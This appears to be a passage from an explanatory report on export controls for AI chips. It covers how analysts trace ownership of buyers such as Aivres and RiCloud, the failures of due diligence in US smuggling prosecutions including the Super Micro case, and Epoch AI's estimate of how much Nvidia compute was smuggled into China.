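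The suspension matters less for the most advanced chips than for less advanced equipment, which the head-office test does not cover. For those chips, a company in Singapore wholly owned by a listed Chinese firm already needs a licence because of its parent's head office. The suspension could also matter for joint ventures. If a listed Chinese firm and a Singaporean family each own half of a company, the affiliates rule would clearly cover it, but which owner is the ultimate parent is debatable.

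### What company registers contain

An analyst usually starts with the register in the buyer's home country. Registers differ considerably in what they make public. As the laws stood in 2025, the main differences were:

| Place | What the public can see | Where beneficial owners appear |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Varies by state. California publishes a corporation's officers and directors but not its shareholders. Delaware publishes less. | In a confidential federal database, which since March 2025 has excluded companies formed in the US |
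| Singapore | Directors and shareholders, for a fee | In a central register open to the authorities |
| Malaysia | Directors and shareholders, for a fee | In filings with the Companies Commission, mainly for the authorities |
| Hong Kong | Directors and the shareholders of private companies, for a fee | In a register that each company keeps itself and shows to law enforcement |

The shareholders of a private company are easier to look up in Singapore, Malaysia or Hong Kong than in the United States. But the search may only turn up another company, and if that company is registered somewhere that does not publish shareholders, public records cannot be used to trace the owner any further. Officials can often find out more, but a US seller checking a Malaysian customer has no right to see the Malaysian authorities' records. The seller can ask the customer for the owners' names and refuse to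 sell without them.

The United States nearly had a much more complete register. Under the Corporate Transparency Act of 2021, most small companies had to tell the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network which individuals owned at least 25% of them or had substantial control. In March 2025 the Network exempted every company formed in the United States. Only companies formed abroad and registered to do business in a US state still had to report, and they no longer had to name owners who were US persons. The database was never open to the public, so the change mainly affected investigators and banks. Officials lost one of the few ways to look up the owners of a newly formed US company without a subpoena.

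### Joining the records

Registers rarely show a buyer's full ownership, so analysts look for names, addresses and dates that recur in different sources. Stock-exchange filings are often the best source for large groups, since listed companies must disclose their subsidiaries and main shareholders. In Hong Kong, for example, shareholders must declare a stake in a listed company once it reaches 5%.

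Chinese procurement notices, in which public bodies announce what they want to buy and who won the contract, can show who bought a chip and who supplied it. C4ADS reviewed over 100,000 procurement documents for a New York Times investigation in 2024 and identified 12 state-affiliated buyers of restricted Nvidia chips. Some of the names in the documents were on the Entity List. Costello (2026), of the research company WireScreen, reviewed more than 3,800 Chinese military and government records and traced a network of 374 companies and institutions, including shell companies.

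Ownership records help identify buyers and suppliers. A Chinese state institute bought four A100s from Unigroup Guoxin. C4ADS used corporate records to identify the company as a subsidiary of Tsinghua Unigroup, a state-linked technology conglomerate. C4ADS also flagged a tender from Shanghai Maritime University for two A800 chips and ten gaming cards, because the university had supplied a ship-design institute ultimately owned by a state defence manufacturer.

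The first of these is an ownership link, but the second is only a business relationship. The university wanted the hardware to control a container terminal remotely, and it had not yet awarded the contract. C4ADS argues that universities use their academic status to obscure military ties. That may be right in some cases, but a former customer in the defence industry is not enough to show who would use the chips.

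Companies that share an address or a director do not necessarily have the same owner. A company-services firm may provide the same office address to hundreds of unrelated clients. BIS has put some addresses on the Entity List because so much diversion is associated with them, but the affiliates rule does not automatically extend to the subsidiaries of every company registered there. A shared address is stronger evidence of common ownership if the companies also have the same director, phone number or bank account.

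Company websites can reveal commercial ties that registers don't record. CBS News found that the server builder 2CRSi listed Greg Lui's firm Topmost as an "authorized partner", according to Republic World's *Nvidia’s Chips Reaching China?*. Lui has pleaded not guilty to the smuggling charges. 2CRSi has not been accused of wrongdoing and says it reported a customer to the authorities.

### Aivres and Inspur

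Aivres is a server builder in California that was formerly named after its Chinese parent, Inspur. BIS put Inspur Group on the Entity List in March 2023 but did not name all of its dozens of affiliates. The Taipei Times (2023) reported that suppliers such as Nvidia and Cisco could still deal with the unlisted affiliates at the time. Two years later BIS added six more Inspur companies, five in China and one in Taiwan, according to BusinessLIVE's *Dozens more Chinese entities added to US export blacklist, including Inspur units* (2025), but it did not add Aivres.

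The name changed soon after the first listing. A lawsuit by the US server builder HPE alleges that Inspur Systems became Aivres Systems in May 2023 and that Inspur Asset Holdings became Betapex that September, according to a case summary by Ex Parte. Data Center Dynamics' *HPE files lawsuit against Inspur alleging patent infringement and deceptive business practices* reports that HPE accuses the group of rebranding partly to hide patent infringement and partly to keep trading in the United States. These are one party's allegations in a commercial dispute. The group's main listed company also changed its name, from Inspur Electronic Information Industry to IEIT Systems, according to a Hong Kong exchange filing on HKEXnews. A search for "Inspur" alone could miss all three companies.

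It is harder to establish who owns Aivres now. The available accounts disagree:

- **August 2023:** IEIT's half-year report listed Aivres as a wholly owned subsidiary, according to a chronology in Asia Times.
- **April 2024:** IEIT's annual report no longer mentioned Aivres. A Chinese financial columnist says that it had become a sister company.
- **November 2025:** The Wall Street Journal reported that Inspur held 33% of Aivres.
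- **2026:** Some Chinese commentators have claimed that China Greatwall, a state-owned company that is not on the Entity List, now fully controls Aivres. They cite no official announcement.

IBTimes UK also mentions court filings that describe Aivres as an indirect subsidiary of IEIT. The 33% may therefore be an indirect share. In July 2025 Inspur Group and its affiliates held 32.37% of IEIT, according to FilingReader (2025), an automated summary of exchange filings. If IEIT still owned all of Aivres, their economic share of Aivres would also be 32.37%, close to the reported figure. This is only a guess, but it matters because a 33% stake sounds like a minority investment, whereas full ownership by IEIT would make Aivres an ordinary subsidiary.

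The affiliates rule would not cover Aivres even if the ownership stake were 100%, because Aivres is a US company. It therefore makes no difference that 33% is below the rule's 50% threshold, as Asia Times notes. Nvidia's sales to Aivres in California are domestic and do not need an export licence.

Aivres exported at least $5.6 billion of technology from the United States to Southeast Asia between April 2024 and February 2026, according to an analysis of trade records by the New York Times and the data firm ImportGenius. More than $3 billion of this was computers with Blackwell chips and other Nvidia equipment. The newspaper's article, republished in The Indian Express as *How a blacklisted Chinese tech giant kept buying America's best AI chips*, lists Megaspeed and other companies that serve Alibaba and ByteDance among the recipients.

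US law also prohibits companies anywhere from buying restricted products on behalf of a company on the Entity List. If Aivres bought chips for Inspur's use, it could break the law however large or small each shareholder's stake. Contracts, payments and instructions from the parent would be better evidence of this than a share register. Federal officials have begun looking into Aivres, but their progress is unclear. IBTimes UK notes that the trade records do not establish an illegal transfer to China.

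Inspur and Aivres did not respond to the New York Times, and Aivres did not respond to CBS News. Nvidia told the Times that it does not support "diverted products" and that it sells to well-known partners who work with it to comply with export rules.

### RiCloud AI and Yuxing

RiCloud AI is easier to trace. It is a data-centre company in San Jose, and CBS News identified its parent as Yuxing InfoTech, which is listed in Hong Kong and headquartered in Shenzhen. Nvidia made RiCloud a partner in December 2025, about ten weeks after RiCloud was incorporated, and later made it a "preferred" cloud partner, with priority access to advanced chips. RiCloud would probably have had to report its beneficial owners under the Corporate Transparency Act as originally applied, but US companies were already exempt when it was set up.

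Yuxing's chief executive and co-owner, Cong Yu, has a degree from a Chinese military college and heads a related RiCloud company in California. Neither fact shows that the Chinese military controls RiCloud or uses its servers. The US government has not accused RiCloud or Yuxing of wrongdoing.

A more puzzling customer of RiCloud is Agencia Comercial Spirits, a Taiwanese whisky importer that had a net income of $609,000 in 2025. In 2026 it agreed to lease 300 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips from RiCloud for $120 million. Republic World reports that Agencia made data-centre commitments of at least $488 million after "Li" became its chairman. This appears to mean Li Qiang, who also chairs RiCloud's parent, Yuxing. If so, an analyst would want to know who is paying for the servers and who will use them. Agencia is listed on Nasdaq, so its filings should show who is paying. A shared chairman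 could also have an ordinary explanation, such as one businessman expanding two companies into the same industry.

The legal position depends on where the servers are. If RiCloud buys and installs them in the United States, it does not export any hardware. If a supplier ships them to a RiCloud site abroad, the head-office test would apply because Yuxing's head office is in Shenzhen.

The Outlook India and IBTimes UK articles include no reply from RiCloud or Yuxing. Nvidia did not answer questions from CBS News about its background checks on RiCloud. Agencia did not respond either, but in February it described the new business as part of a review of opportunities outside whisky.

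### Old records and new companies

A correct ownership chart can soon become outdated. IEIT's filings stopped mentioning Aivres in 2024, so anyone relying on the last filing that names it would be using information from 2023. Avellar and Grunewald rate enhanced customer checks, which search corporate filings for links to restricted companies, as "medium" in effectiveness. They consider the checks useful before a sale but unsuitable for ongoing monitoring, since the buyer can change hands after the servers arrive.

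Ownership records can miss a new company's link to a sanctioned one. After the US put the Chinese server builder Sugon on the Entity List in 2019, some of its former executives formed a new company, Nettrix. Within six months it was one of China's largest makers of AI servers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Sanctioned China firms creating front companies to acquire AI chips, says report*, and Nvidia, Intel and Microsoft could lawfully do business with it. BIS did not list Nettrix until March 2025. The affiliates rule would have helped little unless Sugon owned at least half of Nettrix, because the known link was through people. An analyst would have needed to compare Nettrix's managers with Sugon's.

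The rule would work better against a listed company that sets up new subsidiaries. Kharon's *Managing Export Controls Compliance Across Advanced Technology Sectors* describes the Chinese chip designer Biren doing this after its listing. Kharon sells ownership data, so it has a commercial interest in emphasising the problem, but BIS gave the same tactic as its reason for the rule.

Finding a Chinese owner does not by itself prove a violation. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*, lawyers considered it legal for the Shanghai startup INF Tech to use 2,300 Nvidia chips in Jakarta, in servers from Aivres. That was before BIS extended its controls to large-scale remote access in November 2026.

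BIS can also restrict a company without establishing that a listed party owns it. On 16 November 2026, the Malaysian company MSFusion said that it had no equity links with Megaspeed and was free of outside control. A week later BIS put both companies on the Entity List, according to *Alibaba rejects US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary*, an article in Global Times, a Chinese state media outlet. BIS based the listings on a risk of diversion, so MSFusion's listing could stand even if its denial was entirely accurate.

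## Where do shell companies and reseller chains break the trail?

Shipping papers and share registers are reliable only if the people who fill them in tell the truth. In at least six recent US cases, prosecutors say those people lied so that AI chips could reach China. The court documents are the best public evidence of where tracing fails, because they describe what the sellers checked and what investigators later found. However, they are a biased sample, because undetected schemes don't end up in court.

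In the best-documented cases, the sellers asked questions, but their checks tended to fail because the answers came from the buyer or from colleagues who wanted the sale to go ahead.

### The Super Micro case

In March 2026, prosecutors in New York charged three men over the alleged diversion of Super Micro's servers: Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, the company's co-founder and then a board member; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers from Super Micro in 2024 and 2025 and claimed to be the end user, but large numbers of them allegedly went on to customers in China. Prosecutors call the buyer "Company-1". Bloomberg has identified it as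 OBON, a company in Bangkok, according to Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*, which includes no reply from OBON.

Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States, shipped them to its own facilities in Taiwan and then delivered them to Company-1. A logistics company allegedly repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. Super Micro's delivery records could therefore have been accurate without showing where the servers went after Company-1.

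Super Micro's compliance staff noticed the buyer's rapid growth. CRN's *Supermicro Co-Founder, Two Others Charged In Alleged Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Operation*, which quotes the indictment at length, reports that the buyer, Company-1, was already Super Micro's eleventh most profitable customer in the world by the last quarter of fiscal 2024, when it brought in about $99.7 million in revenue. Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million of servers went to China through Company-1 between late April and mid-May 2025, about five times that quarterly revenue in roughly three weeks.

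As the orders grew, the compliance team put holds on shipments and began audits, according to Nonproarchive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Prosecutors say Liaw and Chang worked to have the holds removed. The defendants allegedly pressed some compliance staff to authorise shipments and shared draft answers to the team's questions, with false information about Company-1's sales and operations.

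The defendants allegedly helped to produce false lease agreements showing that Company-1 had enough data-centre space, which suggests that someone at Super Micro had also asked where the servers would go. Chang is accused of arranging for a "friendly" auditor and of working with Company-1's executives to manage access during audits. For an audit in August 2025, the defendants allegedly filled a warehouse with non-working replica servers. Fortune (2026) describes a team on site to set up thousands of them. Some of the replicas allegedly reappeared in December 2025, when the Commerce Department came to check that the servers were still where Super Micro had delivered them.

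Nearly everything the auditors could examine therefore came from the buyer or from people involved in the sale. Counting servers and reading their labels would not have helped much, because the replicas allegedly carried serial-number stickers. The leases would have been easier to check. A landlord or an electricity supplier could have confirmed whether Company-1 had the space and the power, and neither had an obvious reason to lie. The audit also came too late to do more than discover the loss of the spring servers, which had been gone for about three months by August 2025.

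The Justice Department's announcement does not explain how the investigation began. The strongest evidence it has published is surveillance footage that it says shows Sun and another broker preparing the replicas before the December inspection. The department also describes encrypted messages about order quantities, delivery locations in China and ways to mislead the compliance team. The indictment came only about three months after the inspection. In *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026), David Rybicki, a lawyer at K&L Gates, says most export investigations take years. Investigators were therefore probably already interested in Company-1 when they went to the warehouse.

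Sun is the only defendant convicted so far. *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to break export controls. His sentencing is due on 8 September 2027, according to *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in China technology case* (UA.News). Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang has not appeared in court. *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026) reports that the court moved Liaw's trial from November 2026 to March 2027, after his lawyer disclosed a grand jury subpoena to Super Micro. That article is the only source for the new date. Sun's plea makes it hard to dispute that somebody diverted servers to China, but it does not establish what Liaw or Chang did or knew.

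Super Micro is not a defendant. Its chief executive called the company a victim of schemes that "deceived both federal authorities and our internal compliance team" (Liang (2026), in *A Letter from CEO Charles Liang*). If he is right, at least one official check failed too. The company hired a law firm and forensic accountants, who reported to two of its directors. In August 2026, the company said that its current senior managers had not known about the scheme. This statement does not cover Liaw, who had left the board in March.

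### Nvidia's reply on growth plans

US officials think that Nvidia should also have noticed something. They told Bloomberg that OBON lacked the data-centre space, about 100 megawatts, to run the servers it was buying. A rough calculation supports the figure:

- The H100 servers in one of Greg Lui's alleged orders cost about $280,000 each. At that price, $2.5 billion buys about 8,900 servers, or 71,000 chips at eight per server.
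- Servers with newer chips cost more. At an assumed $400,000 each, the money buys 6,250 servers, or 50,000 chips.
- At the same assumed 1 to 2 kilowatts per chip as in the Megaspeed comparison, the total comes to between 50 and 142 megawatts.

According to Engadget, the AI data centres operating in Thailand total a few hundred megawatts. A new company needing 100 megawatts would have been one of the largest operators in the country and well known in the industry.

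Nvidia rejects the criticism. A spokesperson called a startup's growth plan in a friendly country "an opportunity for America, not a 'red flag' to be feared", and said startups can use Nvidia-powered servers to raise money for infrastructure, including data-centre space. Nobody has accused Nvidia of helping smugglers.

The reply is reasonable as far as new orders go. Servers can take a long time to arrive, and a startup may need a confirmed order before a lender or landlord will deal with it. If sellers refused every customer without a finished data centre, they would turn away many honest ones. Also, Nvidia sold to Super Micro, which was in a better position to know Company-1.

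But Super Micro delivered servers to Company-1 over many months, and a company that has received hundreds of millions of dollars of hardware should be able to show where it is. If the data centre isn't ready, the company should have unopened servers in a warehouse and a contract for power. An investor's blog, waterboystocks, quotes a message from the indictment asking roughly how many servers the buyer could take each month. Its stated purpose was to present the request in a form Nvidia would accept, to secure an allocation of B200 chips. If the quotation is accurate, the people arranging the sale helped to shape the forecast, and Nvidia had an opportunity to ask about it.

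BIS advises sellers to resolve such doubts before shipping. In a letter to Nvidia published by the Senate Banking Committee, Senator Elizabeth Warren quotes BIS's warning that a seller who proceeds despite an unexplained red flag risks having "knowledge" of a violation. The EAR gives "knowledge" a specific legal meaning. A growth plan alone is weak evidence of diversion, but it becomes much stronger if the servers keep arriving and nobody outside the deal can find the data centre.

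### The $170 million order

Nvidia's checks seem to have worked in another case. In March 2026 prosecutors in Georgia charged Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English with conspiring to smuggle AI chips to China through Thailand. They allege that English, of Atlanta, claimed to represent a Thai company when he ordered 750 servers for about $170 million from a California hardware company in October 2023. The chips in 600 of them needed a licence for export to China. Prosecutors say he signed a certificate stating that none were going there, and paid more than $20 million towards the order in January 2024.

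According to the Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*, English then asked the seller to add Zheng and Kelly to an email discussion of the compliance review. The seller replied that Zheng's company was in China and that it was "odd" for nobody from the Thai company to be on the list. In February the chip maker did its own review and tried and failed to verify the end user in Thailand, and the sale fell through.

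An Nvidia spokesperson told CRN that "our due diligence process works well" and that the would-be smugglers had received no chips from the company (CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*). That seems fair for this order, because even with a signed certificate and a $20 million payment, Nvidia looked beyond the server builder's customer to the company that was supposed to use the machines.

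The case also shows how easily a broker can try again through another company. In April 2024, two months after the failed review, English allegedly approached the same hardware company on behalf of a second Thai company and asked for 500 servers. That deal also failed. Compliance teams that record only the customer's name can miss a returning broker, because the first Thai company's name would not have helped a seller screen the second, while English's name would have.

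CRN links the servers in this case to Super Micro, the same server builder as in the Company-1 case. If that is right, Super Micro's checks had very different results with two Southeast Asian buyers in 2024. One difference is that English and his partners had no known ally inside the company, while Company-1 allegedly had a co-founder's help. Another is that the chip maker tried to verify the end user independently in English's case. Two cases are too few to say which difference mattered more.

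### Operation Gatekeeper

The Justice Department's Operation Gatekeeper uncovered a network that bought Nvidia chips inside the United States and, from October 2024, illegally exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of them. Arnold & Porter (2025), a law firm, says the network used straw purchasers (people who buy in their own name for a hidden customer), domestic warehouses and deliberate rebranding.

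Texas businessman Alan Hao Hsu and his Houston shell company, Hao Global, have pleaded guilty. Their first purchase was the 60 baseboards that Lenovo believed were for a US customer. The Wire China reports that the plan was to buy more than 7,000 chips from Lenovo in total, with two Chinese companies paying through intermediaries in Thailand, Singapore, Malaysia, China and Taiwan.

In the second purchase, Lenovo and Hao Global's bank could each see only part of the trail. On 15 January 2025 Fortune Global, a logistics company in Hong Kong, sent Hao Global $1.5 million. Two days later Hsu paid Lenovo the same amount as a deposit on a $55.6 million order for 300 baseboards. Lenovo would have seen a deposit from a Texas customer. The bank could see that the money had just arrived from Hong Kong, but had no reason to know which chips it was for.

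On paper, Fortune Global belongs entirely to one person, Wang Lei. The Wire China found that its website had been registered with an email address from Shengda, a logistics company in Shenzhen, and that one of its suppliers had called it a Shengda subsidiary in regulatory filings. These are good reasons to suspect that Shengda controls Fortune Global, though they don't prove it. Shengda did not respond to questions, and Fortune Global's website went offline after the reporters got in touch.

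Hsu told Lenovo that the second order was for an AI company in Thailand. BIS agents detained the first 32 baseboards in Atlanta in February 2025. The network then turned to warehouses around New York. BIS investigators allege that workers there covered Nvidia's name and barcodes with labels for a meaningless brand. Investigators found five shipments relabeled this way. Prosecutors say the exporters declared the goods as "adapters" and sent them to Canada, probably on the way to China.

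The network fell after agents received a tip in early May 2025 about pallets of Nvidia chips in a New Jersey warehouse. Two days later BIS sent an undercover agent there, and officers then quietly removed the chips. The smugglers apparently believed thieves had taken them. Someone linked to Fortune Global offered the undercover agent a $1 million ransom. After a team came to inspect the goods, an associate paid the ransom into a government-controlled account. BIS detained the chips when three lorries arrived to collect them.

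Prosecutors accuse Fanyue Gong, who owns a New York technology company, of directing the relabelling. They accuse Benlin Yuan, who runs the US subsidiary of Asiacom, a Beijing data-centre company, of organising the inspection team. Both have pleaded not guilty. Asiacom did not respond to The Wire China.

Lenovo called the first transaction "a standard U.S. domestic sale" to a customer who had falsified its identity, paperwork and compliance assurances. It said that it had cooperated fully with the authorities, and nothing in the court documents indicates that it took part in the scheme. Erich Grunewald, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, says that Nvidia would not really be to blame if a server builder failed to do its own checks, and asks whether Lenovo should have checked more carefully. Arguably it should have, because the first order alone was for up to 480 H100s, which need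 a data centre, and a seller could reasonably have asked a small Texas company which data centre would house them.

In a Florida case that also involved a domestic buyer, prosecutors allege that Hon Ning Ho and Cham Li set up a fake property company in Tampa as a front for sending Nvidia chips to China through Thailand and Malaysia. They told the court that 400 A100s got through between October 2024 and January 2025. Gerut reports that law enforcement disrupted two later attempts, involving ten supercomputers with H100s and 50 separate H200s. When the buyer is a domestic company like this one, the only warning sign may be that its line of business is an unlikely one for buying such chips.

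### When the payments do not match

ALX Solutions of El Monte, California, appears to have exported its chips openly but under false descriptions. Its owners, Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang, allegedly founded it shortly after the October 2022 controls and sent tens of millions of dollars' worth of chips to China. The Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint* describes at least 21 alleged shipments to freight forwarders and shipping companies in Singapore and Malaysia.

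Investigators compared the recipients on the export records with the companies that paid ALX and found that none of the recipients had paid anything. The money came from companies in Hong Kong and China, including $1 million from a Chinese company in January 2024. Prosecutors say a later search of the office and the defendants' phones found messages about shipping chips through Malaysia to avoid US controls.

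This appears to be the Metacarbon case, in which the supposed end user in Singapore did not exist, although the Department's announcement does not name the company. A seller that checks only whether an order form is complete would accept an invented customer. Looking the company up in Singapore's register or visiting its address takes more effort but does not depend on the buyer's honesty.

### The points of failure

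The cases differ in scale, but the trail breaks in a few recurring places:

| Point of failure | Example | What revealed it | Legal position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each seller checks only its direct buyer | $170 million order for a Thai company | The chip maker tried to verify the end user itself | Three people charged; sale never completed |
| Evidence comes from the party being checked | Replica servers and false leases at Company-1 | Warehouse cameras and messages | Sun pleaded guilty |
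| Sales staff influence audits | Holds on Company-1's orders removed; "friendly" auditor | Main published evidence is the defendants' messages | Liaw denies the charges; Chang has not appeared |
| Domestic sales escape export checks | Hao Global's first purchase from Lenovo | Not public; a tip about a warehouse later exposed the wider network | Hsu and Hao Global pleaded guilty; Gong and Yuan deny the charges |
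| Forwarders control the paperwork | ALX Solutions' shipments | Payments did not come from the stated recipients | Two people charged |
| Records stop at borders | Servers sold in Singapore and sent to Malaysia | Police inquiry in Singapore; final destination unclear | Three people charged with fraud |

In most of these cases, the useful evidence came from sources the buyer did not control, such as a bank, an informant or the chip maker's own staff. More paperwork from the buyer would probably have added little. An auditor chosen by neither the buyer nor the sales team would be harder to mislead but would still need outside evidence to compare with what was in the warehouse.

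Checks limited to the direct buyer get weaker with every extra reseller. In 2026 Taiwanese authorities arrested three people over Super Micro servers that had reportedly travelled from Taiwan through Japan. The arrests were apparently an early stage of the case in which prosecutors later indicted nine people. Super Micro said that it had sold the servers to an authorised reseller and had helped the investigators, according to Tom's Hardware. The authorisation shows that Super Micro had vetted the reseller at some point, but not who the reseller's customers were. Thauberger (2026), Super Micro's chief revenue officer, told customers that managing distribution through several tiers is a challenge for the whole industry. It is, but Super Micro chooses its resellers and could require them to name their customers as a condition of supply.

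Freight forwarders can make a shipment appear to have reached its destination. If a US filing names a forwarder in Malaysia as the recipient, it may be accurate about the next stop but not show where the goods end up. Payments can help identify these cases, because a forwarder normally earns a fee for moving goods and has no reason to buy them. Greg Lui's company allegedly received $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies, which looks much more like the price of the servers than freight charges, though the shipping companies could also have collected the money for a client.

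Tracing fails at borders partly for legal reasons. Singapore has charged Alan Wei Zhaolun, Aaron Woon Guo Jie and Jenny Lim with misleading Dell in 2024 by claiming that a company called Aperia International would be the end user of Dell servers, according to The Standard's *Singapore charges one more individual with AI chip fraud*. Dell and Super Micro had supplied the servers in the investigation to companies in Singapore, which sent them on to Malaysia. Malaysian records would have to show what happened next. Singapore does not enforce US export controls, so the charges concern the alleged lie to Dell. Prosecutors could win the case without proving where the servers ended up.

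## How much AI hardware escapes tracing?

In April 2026 Epoch AI published a statistical estimate of how much AI hardware had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, including unreported smuggling. The median estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% chance that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million.

An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, measured here in 8-bit operations per second. An older A100 counts as about a third of one, and a newer B200 as about 2.5. The estimate covers only hardware that physically entered China.

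A smuggled chip has to leave the lawful supply chain outside China and then reach a user in China. Epoch AI therefore estimated the amount of smuggling twice, once from chips leaving the supply chain and once from chips reaching users in China, and combined the results.

### Counting from alleged diversions

The first estimate starts from a list of 12 alleged cases in 2024 and 2025, which excludes attempts known to have failed. The cases total about 282,000 H100-equivalents. The Super Micro servers account for about 141,000 and the chips missing from Megaspeed's sites for about 111,000, together almost 90% of the total. The other ten cases add up to roughly 30,000.

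Epoch AI then makes three adjustments:

- **Arrival in China.** It assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion of Super Micro servers went to China. The indictment alleges that most of them did. For Megaspeed the range runs from none of the 50,000 missing chips to all of them.
- **Accuracy of the reports.** Some allegations will be false or overstated, so it keeps about 80% of the total (90% interval: 61% to 94%).
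- **Detection.** It assumes that journalists and officials have noticed about 25% of all diversion. The main text gives a 90% interval of 10% to 80% for this rate, while a note gives 10% to 60%.

A simplified version of the calculation uses one typical value for each adjustment:

1. Take 75% of the Super Micro figure (106,000), half of the Megaspeed figure (55,500) and all of the other cases (30,000). The total is about 191,000.
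2. Keep 80% of that, or 153,000.
3. Divide by the detection rate. If 153,000 is a quarter of all diversion, the whole is 612,000.

The last step matters most:

| Assumed detection rate | Estimated total (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1,530,000 |
| 25% | 612,000 |
| 60% | 255,000 |
| 80% | 191,000 |

The estimate has a long upper tail because lowering the rate from 25% to 10% adds more than 900,000, while raising it from 25% to 80% removes only about 420,000.

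Epoch AI's median estimate for this count is about 530,000, with a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate comes from a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly picks a random value for every uncertain input and records the spread of answers. The hand calculation changes only the detection rate. It also assumes that the middle of each range is the most typical value, which may not match the simulation. When several quantities with lopsided distributions are multiplied and divided, the median result usually differs from the result of using each quantity's median.

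The hand calculation still shows how much the result depends on one unresolved case, Megaspeed's missing chips. With a 25% detection rate, the total is 434,000 if none of those chips went to China and 790,000 if all of them did.

### Counting from sellers in China

Selling export-controlled chips is legal inside China, so sellers can advertise and reporters can find them. The Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors in July 2024 and spoke to 25. A month later, the New York Times found nearly 100 shops claiming to sell the chips and spoke to 11.

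The second estimate multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells. Epoch AI took this method from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a working paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. For 2024, both assume between 38 and 150 sellers, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. The range for chips per seller is so wide because news reports suggest an average of around 200 a year but also describe single orders of 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800.

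Because these figures could be several times too high or too low, the geometric mean of each range is a suitable central estimate. It gives about 75 sellers moving 1,560 chips each, for a total of roughly 118,000 chips. Epoch AI assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such sellers, which raises the total to 144,000 for 2024. The 75 sellers would account for anywhere from 15,000 chips, if each moved 200, to 900,000, if each moved 12,000.

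Epoch AI had fewer reports to draw on for 2025, so it assumes a wider range of 20 to 200 sellers. It also allows for much larger sellers between April and July, when the US government had stopped sales of the H20 to China. The Financial Times found that more than $1 billion of Nvidia chips had entered China illegally in three months. Gate of the Era, an Anhui company registered only that February, sold nearly $400 million of them, according to *Smugles for milliarder* (2025), an account of the investigation in the Norwegian newspaper Finansavisen.

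This second count gives a median of about 700,000 H100-equivalents and a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

### The combined result

Epoch AI combines the two counts, giving more weight to the diversion count because indictments contain specific quantities. A plain average of the two medians would be 615,000, and the extra weight on diversions should lower it. The published median is higher, at 660,000, because the simulation averages random draws from two distributions with long upper tails, which Epoch AI acknowledges raises the median and narrows the interval. The method of combining the counts therefore adds at least 45,000 to the median, though this is small compared with the other uncertainties.

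The estimated 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents are about 3% of the world's AI compute and roughly a third of China's. The second share depends on how much compute China obtained by other means. Chip Briefing's *Weekly*, a newsletter, cites an Epoch AI figure of about 1.16 million H100-equivalents for Chinese companies at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled and offshore chips. If the smuggled chips are added to that figure, they make up 36% of the total, or between 20% and 58% across the smuggling estimate's interval.

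### The CNAS and ChinaTalk estimates

| Estimate, in H100-equivalents (90% interval) | 2024 | 2025 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist (CNAS), as converted by Epoch AI | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | – | – |
| ChinaTalk | 140,000, taken from CNAS | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

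In a CNAS report, Grunewald and Fist estimated how many AI chips were smuggled to China, with a median of about 140,000. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in the China technology newsletter ChinaTalk, counts each of those chips as an H100. Epoch AI converts them to fewer H100 equivalents because it interprets the CNAS estimate as including many A100s. For 2025, Epoch AI assumes more Blackwell chips than ChinaTalk does, which explains much of the gap between their totals.

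Where the three estimates cover the same period, each median falls within the others' intervals, but this agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks because the estimates share sources. ChinaTalk reuses the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI reuses the CNAS ranges for sellers. The estimates also draw on the same few news investigations, as do other experts. Allen's *Written Testimony* to a House committee, for example, cites The Information's interviews with people in eight smuggling networks, each with a completed deal worth more than $100 million.

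Grunewald and Fist searched three Chinese websites and found 57 listings for restricted servers and 75 for single cards. Sellers who stated their stock had an average of about 1,200 chips per server listing and 400 per card listing. If these averages held for every listing, the total would be 98,400 chips. But only some sellers on one of the sites stated their stock, and some listings were probably fake, so the search mainly shows that a market exists.

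The estimates also change a lot with new evidence. In October 2023, Grunewald and Fist's median forecast was that 12,500 chips would be smuggled in 2024. Their later median for the same year was eleven times as high. The Super Micro indictment alone led ChinaTalk to raise its median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000.

The CNAS model included a second smuggling route, in which a real cloud company buys chips in bulk and diverts some of them. Grunewald and Fist gave only a 20% chance that smugglers were using this route on a large scale in 2024 alongside the small sellers. The Megaspeed allegations would fit this route, and Super Micro's buyer also posed as a large end user. If buyers like these are common, counting small sellers is a poor way to find them.

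### How reliable is the estimate?

The detection rate is the weakest part of Epoch AI's estimate. Epoch AI based it partly on the detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which it puts at 25% and 33%. It argues that chip smuggling is easier to detect than some other illicit trade because catching a repeat offender can reveal earlier shipments. That is plausible, but nobody has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling.

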